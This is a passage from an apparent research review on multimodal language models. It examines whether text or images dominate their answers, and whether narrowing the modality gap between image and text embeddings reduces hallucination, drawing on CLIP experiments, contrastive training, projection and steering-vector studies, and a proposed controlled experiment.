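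With undamaged inputs, the text provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, depending on the model and dataset. The table shows how this ratio combined with the weights in Qwen3.5-4B. A product above 1 favours the text.

| Dataset | Text evidence / image evidence | Text weight / image weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Everyday photographs | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
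| Real-world scenes | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

Qwen3.5-4B gave the image more weight on every dataset, but the text still prevailed on two of them because its evidence was much stronger. GLM-4.6V-Flash also gave the image more weight. Gemma 3 4B weighted the two about equally or slightly favoured text, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave text up to 1.45 times as much weight as the image. This last result conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that Qwen2.5-VL favours the image, so a model's apparent bias may depend on its size or on how researchers measure the bias.

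Part of the text's advantage comes from the experiment's design, because the passages state their answers outright while the images need interpretation. Barua and colleagues also compared the probabilities of two fixed answers, and the more probable one may not be what the model would write freely.

Some newer commercial models strongly favour the image. In *Beyond Text-Dominance* (April 2026), Yan, Cao and colleagues tested ten models that accept sound as well as text and images. They gave each model a sentence, a picture and a recording that all described different things, and asked which option best described what the example was "mainly about". Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the picture 72% of the time and the sentence 7% of the time, and eight of the ten models chose the picture more than half the time. When only a sentence and a picture conflicted, all ten favoured the picture.

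Yan and colleagues contrast this with the text dominance of older models, but the tests differ too much to show a change over time. Deng and colleagues added a description written to support a particular wrong answer, whereas these sentences were as short as "the bird is squawking". The question also had no correct answer, so choosing the picture was a preference rather than an error.

### What remains of "text wins"

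Text does not always outweigh the image, but it tends to when it states an answer outright and the model has to work to get one from the image. In the waterlily prompt, for example, the text gives the number of flowers, while the model has to count them in the image. This pattern also fits Rudman and colleagues' finding that models copied false numbers more often for larger groups, which are harder to count. Text may have a further advantage when it comes after the image.

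The copying explanation doesn't need the general rule, since copying heads can compete with heads that promote the image.

These results give more mixed support to the training explanation. If models favoured text because they were trained on so much of it, then models built on language models should generally favour it, but InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision don't. This objection applies less to the idea that training questions nearly always describe their pictures correctly. That idea concerns the user's own request, whereas the false text in these experiments came mostly from captions and passages, which a model can treat as separate sources.

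Hua and colleagues found that LLaVA-OneVision favoured the picture over a conflicting caption, even when they asked about the caption. Yet in Rudman and colleagues' colour test, the model nearly always repeated a false colour given in the request. The prompts in that test were ambiguous, but the result suggests that a model can favour the image over a caption and still accept a false description in the user's request.

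## Whether narrowing the modality gap reduces hallucination

If the modality gap makes models follow the prompt over the image, then narrowing the gap without changing anything else should reduce hallucination and make answers less sensitive to wording. Widening it should do the opposite. Researchers have both narrowed and widened the gap, first in CLIP and later in full vision-language models, but nearly every method also changes something else.

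### Moving the gap in CLIP

The simplest way to change CLIP's gap is to slide all the image embeddings and all the caption embeddings towards or away from each other. Liang and colleagues did this without retraining CLIP. They moved each embedding along Δ, the difference between the average image and the average caption, and then rescaled it to length one:

- new image = (x − λΔ), rescaled
- new caption = (y + λΔ), rescaled

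A small positive λ narrows the gap and a negative λ widens it. Liang and colleagues looked for the gap that gave the highest accuracy on each of five classification tasks. A larger gap was best for three tasks and a smaller one for two. The biggest improvement, from 54.1% to 56.5%, came from a smaller gap on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The other tasks improved by less than a percentage point, and the smallest gains may be noise because they picked the best setting for each task.

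A wider gap also made CLIP slightly fairer. When Liang and colleagues increased the gap from 0.82 to 0.97, CLIP assigned offensive labels such as "criminal" to fewer photographs of faces in all seven racial groups. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. They concluded that it isn't clear whether having no gap is desirable.

Larger moves can do substantial damage. Yi and colleagues compared three ways of changing CLIP's embeddings after training: sliding them, removing the few dimensions that most separate images from text, and their own method, which keeps only the directions that image and text embeddings share. The table gives the gap, measured as the angle between the average image and text embeddings, and the accuracy in percent.

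| Method | CIFAR-10: gap | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-100: gap | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ImageNet: gap | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.7° | 89.0 | 74.2° | 65.2 | 71.0° | 63.3 |
| Sliding | 7.0° | 81.0 | 30.5° | 54.5 | 51.7° | 60.4 |
| Removing dimensions | 72.5° | 14.9 | 73.2° | 6.4 | 69.7° | 49.5 |
| Keeping shared directions | 5.4° | 86.4 | 30.4° | 64.5 | 50.4° | 62.5 |

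The sliding method and the method that keeps the shared directions left gaps of nearly the same size, but their accuracy on CIFAR-100 differed by 10 points. Removing dimensions hardly changed the gap but ruined accuracy on both CIFAR datasets. The size of the gap is therefore a poor predictor of how well the altered embeddings work. Even the best method, which almost closed the gap on CIFAR-10, didn't improve on the original embeddings.

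The formula for sliding shows how it can do harm. Before rescaling, the new score between an image and a caption is

new score = x·y − λ(Δ·y) + a constant for that image

The middle term depends on the caption, and it raises the score more for captions that lie farther from the images along the gap, whether or not they describe the picture. In an invented example, the right caption scores 0.30 and a wrong one 0.28, with Δ·y at −0.30 for the right caption and −0.36 for the wrong one. With λ = 0.5, their scores become 0.45 and 0.46, so the wrong caption ranks higher. This fits Yi and colleagues' argument that sliding can change accuracy in either direction. If every caption had the same position along the gap, sliding would not change the rankings.

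Retraining differs from sliding because the encoders can adjust what the embeddings contain while the gap shrinks. A smaller gap could therefore come with better results after retraining, even if it comes with worse results after sliding. The evidence that retraining helps is indirect. Schrodi and colleagues compared finished models and found a link between smaller gaps and better scores after controlling for other factors. Yi and colleagues cite a 2025 attempt by Eslami and de Melo to narrow the gap by retraining CLIP from scratch. Even a clear improvement from such retraining would not show that the smaller gap caused it, since retraining also changes other properties of the embeddings.

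Changing the temperature has the same problem. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at six temperatures and found that the gap shrank steadily as the temperature rose. But the temperature also controls how strongly the loss separates similar captions, so changing it affects more than the gap.

All these results concern matching and classification. They show that a smaller gap is not automatically better, but they can't show what happens inside a language model that receives patch vectors and writes an answer.

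### Writing the question into the picture

Wang, Wang and Cai (2025), in *Cure or Poison?*, tried to avoid the gap instead of closing it. They printed each question on a white band added below the image and sent the picture without a text prompt, reasoning that the model would then not have to combine two kinds of input.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on 1,000 questions from the hardest part of POPE. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to describe the picture instead of answering the question printed in the image, so those two were also given a text instruction, "Answer the questions in the image." The table shows accuracy in percent, with the percentage of "yes" answers in brackets.

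| Where the question appears | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InstructBLIP-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 80.2 (32) | 74.4 (53) | 84.0 (62) |
| Text prompt, with a blank band on the image | 80.5 (33) | 75.0 (53) | 84.0 (62) |
| Text prompt and image | 83.0 (38) | 63.2 (68) | 64.0 (82) |
| Image only | 84.3 (38) | – | – |
| Image, plus the short instruction | 82.1 (43) | 54.0 (99) | 55.0 (99) |

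LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP fell almost to chance accuracy because they answered "yes" to nearly everything. Qwen2.5-VL gained 4.1 points with no text prompt but only 1.9 with the instruction the other two received. The smaller gain is about one standard error for two independent samples of 1,000 questions, so it could easily be random variation.

Qwen2.5-VL's gain on POPE was also not a reduction in hallucination. If half of the 1,000 sampled questions are about present objects, as in POPE as a whole, the figures in the table determine how often the model answered "yes" to each kind:

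- "yes" to present objects = accuracy + share of "yes" answers − 50%
- "yes" to absent objects = share of "yes" answers − accuracy + 50%

With an ordinary text prompt, Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" for about 62% of the objects that were present and 2% of those that were absent. With the question only in the image, the figures were 72% and 4%, and with the added instruction, they were 75% and 11%. The model detected more of the present objects but also reported somewhat more absent ones. The paper's POPE examples all show the improvement in detection, with the model identifying an object, such as a partly hidden chair, that it had previously missed.

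The results for captions support the method better. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL to describe 500 MSCOCO photographs. The share of captions with a hallucinated object was 32.3% with an ordinary prompt, 24.7% with the request printed in the picture instead, and 34.2% with the request in both places. The comparison doesn't include caption length or the number of real objects named, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from captions that mentioned fewer objects.

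Wang and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-VL's improvement to a smaller modality gap. They measured the gap on 35 MSCOCO images, as the average cosine distance in the last layer between the image tokens and the tokens of the model's own caption. The gap was 12% smaller when the request was printed in the picture. But the printed words could themselves bring the image tokens closer to text, without changing how the model handles the rest of the scene. The captions also differed between the two conditions. A more accurate caption may have tokens closer to the image tokens, so the improvement could have caused the smaller gap rather than resulted from it.

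Printing the question also means that every encoder processes it along with the picture, so the patches that show a backpack could take in information from the printed word "backpack" before they reach the language model. The task changes too, because the model has to read the printed question before answering it.

The two failures also show that something other than the gap matters. Wang and colleagues blame the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and the closely related one in InstructBLIP. In CLIP's last layer, the patches containing the printed words had unusually high attention weights. In one pair of pictures showing the same scene with and without the words, Qwen's encoder represented the scene almost identically, while CLIP's representations diverged in the later layers. Wang and colleagues didn't measure the gap in LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP, but if it shrank there too, those models collapsed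 even with a smaller gap.

### Training images and text to match

A more direct approach is to train the model to give images and their captions similar representations. *Hallucination Augmented Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Large Language Model* introduced an early example, HACL. It adds a contrastive loss, similar to CLIP's, to the first training stage, which updates only the projector.

HACL passes the image tokens and the caption through the language model separately, each followed by an end marker. The last layer's vector for that marker summarises the whole input. The loss rewards an image summary v for being closer to the summary t of its own caption than to those of other captions. HACL also adds a false caption, with summary t′, that GPT-4 wrote by changing details of the true one:

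loss = −log [ f(v, t) / ( f(v, t) + f(v, t′) + Σ f(v, other captions) ) ]

Here f is larger for more similar vectors. The false captions include wrong objects, attributes and numbers. A false caption might give the number of waterlilies as four instead of three, so the projector would have to convey that difference.

The study also trained each model with the contrastive loss but without the false captions. This separates the effect of matching images to text in general and the effect of telling true captions from nearly true ones. The table shows the average F1 on POPE.

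| Model | Original | Contrastive loss only | With false captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 66.5 | 69.2 | 78.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 47.4 | 53.5 | 77.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.3 |

In LLaVA, the gap shrank whether or not the contrastive loss included false captions. Without them, the loss produced only 23% of LLaVA's total gain, 20% of MiniGPT-4's and 14% of LLaVA-1.5's. True and false descriptions of a picture separated in the model's representations only when the false captions were included, so most of the benefit seems to come from learning to tell the two apart. However, the false captions may also have narrowed the gap further, because the study only plots the gaps for 200 image-caption pairs and doesn't report their sizes.

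The large gains were also in models that started out weak. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 99% of POPE's questions, and HACL reduced this to about 48%. LLaVA-1.5, which could already tell present objects from absent ones, gained only about one point.

MMHal-Bench, another benchmark in the study, comes closer to testing false presuppositions. Its adversarial questions concern things that aren't in the picture, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 0 to 6. HACL raised LLaVA's average score on these questions from 0.00 to 2.01, but it raised LLaVA-1.5's only from 2.00 to 2.15 and MiniGPT-4's only from 1.83 to 1.85. The study doesn't report these scores for the contrastive loss alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from narrowing the gap.

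The same loss could also do harm. When the language model was trained along with the projector in the first stage, LLaVA-1.5's POPE score was 68.9 instead of 87.3. Low-quality data and the extra task may have made the language model forget what it had learned, according to the study. An objective that pulls images and text together therefore doesn't guarantee fewer hallucinations.

Later methods haven't isolated the effect of the gap either. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) applies a similar idea to video. It creates false captions by making the model choose its most probable words outside the set of correct objects and actions. Training the model to reject these likely errors could reduce hallucination even if the gap stayed the same.

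*Fill the GAP* (2026) trains a model to generate its own visual vectors while reasoning and keeps them within the space that real image vectors occupy. Despite the paper's title, this is different from narrowing the modality gap. The model's overall POPE score rose slightly above the base model's, but almost all of the gain came from questions about absent objects chosen at random. It scored below the base model when the absent objects were common ones or ones that often appear with the objects in the picture.

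*TokenSwap* reduced the text-image performance gap by training models on text in which pictures replaced some of the words. This training makes models better at using pictures in place of words, but the smaller performance gap doesn't show that image and text tokens moved closer together.

### The opposite proposal

Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Language Overwrites Vision* that image tokens are already too close to text. They think training pushes image tokens towards the directions in which text varies most, and that the statistical patterns of language then hide the details of the picture. If they are right, narrowing the gap further should increase hallucination.

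They first found the main directions of variation among caption tokens, k₁, k₂ and so on. They then removed the strongest of these from each image token v:

new v = v − Σ [ (v − m)·kᵢ ] kᵢ

Here m is the average text token. The method requires no training. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 35.2% to 29.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 52.8% to 45.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. POPE scores rose by about one point for both. LLaVA-1.5's captions also included slightly fewer of the real objects (75.1%, down from 77.9%), but Qwen2.5-VL's didn't. In photographs with a dining table but without the people, cups or bottles that often go with one, false reports of those objects fell by more than half on average.

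Saini and colleagues present this as evidence that some gap should remain, but their formula doesn't widen the gap as Liang and colleagues define it. Along each removed direction, the formula moves every image token to the position of the average text token. For example, if text tokens average 2 along one of these directions and image tokens range from 4 to 6, every image token moves to 2. The distance between the average image token and the average text token therefore shrinks or stays the same.

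The spread does change, because text tokens still vary a great deal along these directions while image tokens no longer vary at all. The gap could therefore grow by a measure that includes spread, such as the Modality Integration Rate. Since the same intervention can count as narrowing or widening the gap, depending on the definition, the result doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute. It suggests that particular directions in the image tokens make hallucination more likely. Removing the same number of random directions would be a useful control, but Saini and colleagues' two follow-up tests varied only the number of directions and the layer.

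Their fine-tuning experiment is better controlled than most work in this area. They trained two versions of each projector on the same data for the same time and removed the two strongest text directions in only one. On captions for satellite images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 74.7 with the removal and 72.3 without it, and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 65.4 and 63.5. Extra training can't explain these differences. The score measures overall caption quality, though, and the experiment didn't test hallucination separately or include questions with false presuppositions.

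### Steering images with directions learned from text

The geometric explanation also implies that the language model can't easily use what it learned from text when processing image tokens. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, later published at the ACL conference in July 2026. They added steering vectors from text-only language models to vision-language models built on those same language models.

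In their simplest demonstration, they took a vector for "red" from the text-only Gemma 2 9B and added it to PaliGemma2-10B's image tokens at layer 20 while the model processed a yellow-orange image. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's most probable answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. A direction that represents red in text therefore also shifted the model's answer toward red when added to image tokens.

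For practical tasks, their most successful method used short sentences about a concept such as counting. They averaged the text-only model's activations at the counting words and subtracted the average at the other words in the same sentences:

steering vector = average at counting words − average at other words

They added this vector to the image tokens, the prompt tokens, or both. They chose the layer and strength using several hundred practice questions and compared the results with the best of 30 prompts written by GPT-4o. The table gives percent accuracy on 150 test questions about the relative positions of objects.

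| Model | No change | Best prompt | Steer image tokens | Steer text tokens | Steer both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |

With no retuning of the layer or strength, this method raised accuracy on five other datasets by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for prompting. The largest gain was in counting simple 3D shapes, where Idefics3-8B rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Like the steering vector that Li and colleagues used on WhatIfVis, this vector is the same for every picture, so it can't supply the answer. Idefics3-8B must already have had most of the information it needed to count the shapes.

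These results suggest that text and images share usable directions despite the gap. Two groups of vectors can lie far apart while the same step, such as towards "red", has the same meaning in both, as in the earlier example of a gap that loses no information.

The colour demonstration supports this more strongly than the benchmarks do. In the table, steering only the image tokens improved two models' scores by about three points and slightly lowered the third's. Most of the benefit came from steering the prompt's tokens, which shows that the text-only model's directions still work after training on images, but not that image tokens share them. A vector for attributes such as colour also improved PaliGemma2-3B's answers about position, so some of the gain may not depend on which concept the vector represents. Gan and colleagues measured neither the modality gap nor hallucination.

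### An experiment that changes only the gap

None of the works cited here varies the gap alone and then measures how often a model accepts a false presupposition. A simple version would need no training. Researchers could add the same vector to every image token at the input to the language model:

new v = v + s × (average text token − average image token)

At s = 1 the two averages coincide, and negative values move them further apart. The differences between image tokens stay the same, so the tokens lose no information about the picture. But the language model was trained with the tokens in their original position, so any move might disrupt its processing. Comparing these results with moves of the same length in random directions would help separate the effect of the disturbance from the effect of changing the gap.

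A more convincing version would train several copies of a model on the same pictures and questions for the same number of steps, with an added penalty that holds each copy's gap at a different size:

total loss = loss on answers + c × (measured gap − target gap)²

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers would need to measure the gap in several layers, since it could close at the input and reopen in later layers. They would also need to check that the copies encode the images equally well, for example by testing how accurately a classifier can predict the number of flowers from the image tokens.

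Each copy would then get three prompts about the same photograph: "How many waterlilies are in the image?", "Describe the three waterlilies in the image" and "Describe the four waterlilies in the image". One of the two descriptions gives the correct number, because otherwise a copy that had learned to object to everything would look like a success.

If the modality gap causes the false phrase to influence the model, copies with a larger gap should describe a fourth flower more often, even in pictures that every copy counts correctly. If the rate is the same at every gap size, the gap doesn't explain the waterlily error. A smaller gap might also improve counts when the prompt doesn't include the false number, without making the model more likely to reject that number when it does. The gap would then affect how well the model extracts information from the image, but not whether it uses that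 information over the prompt.
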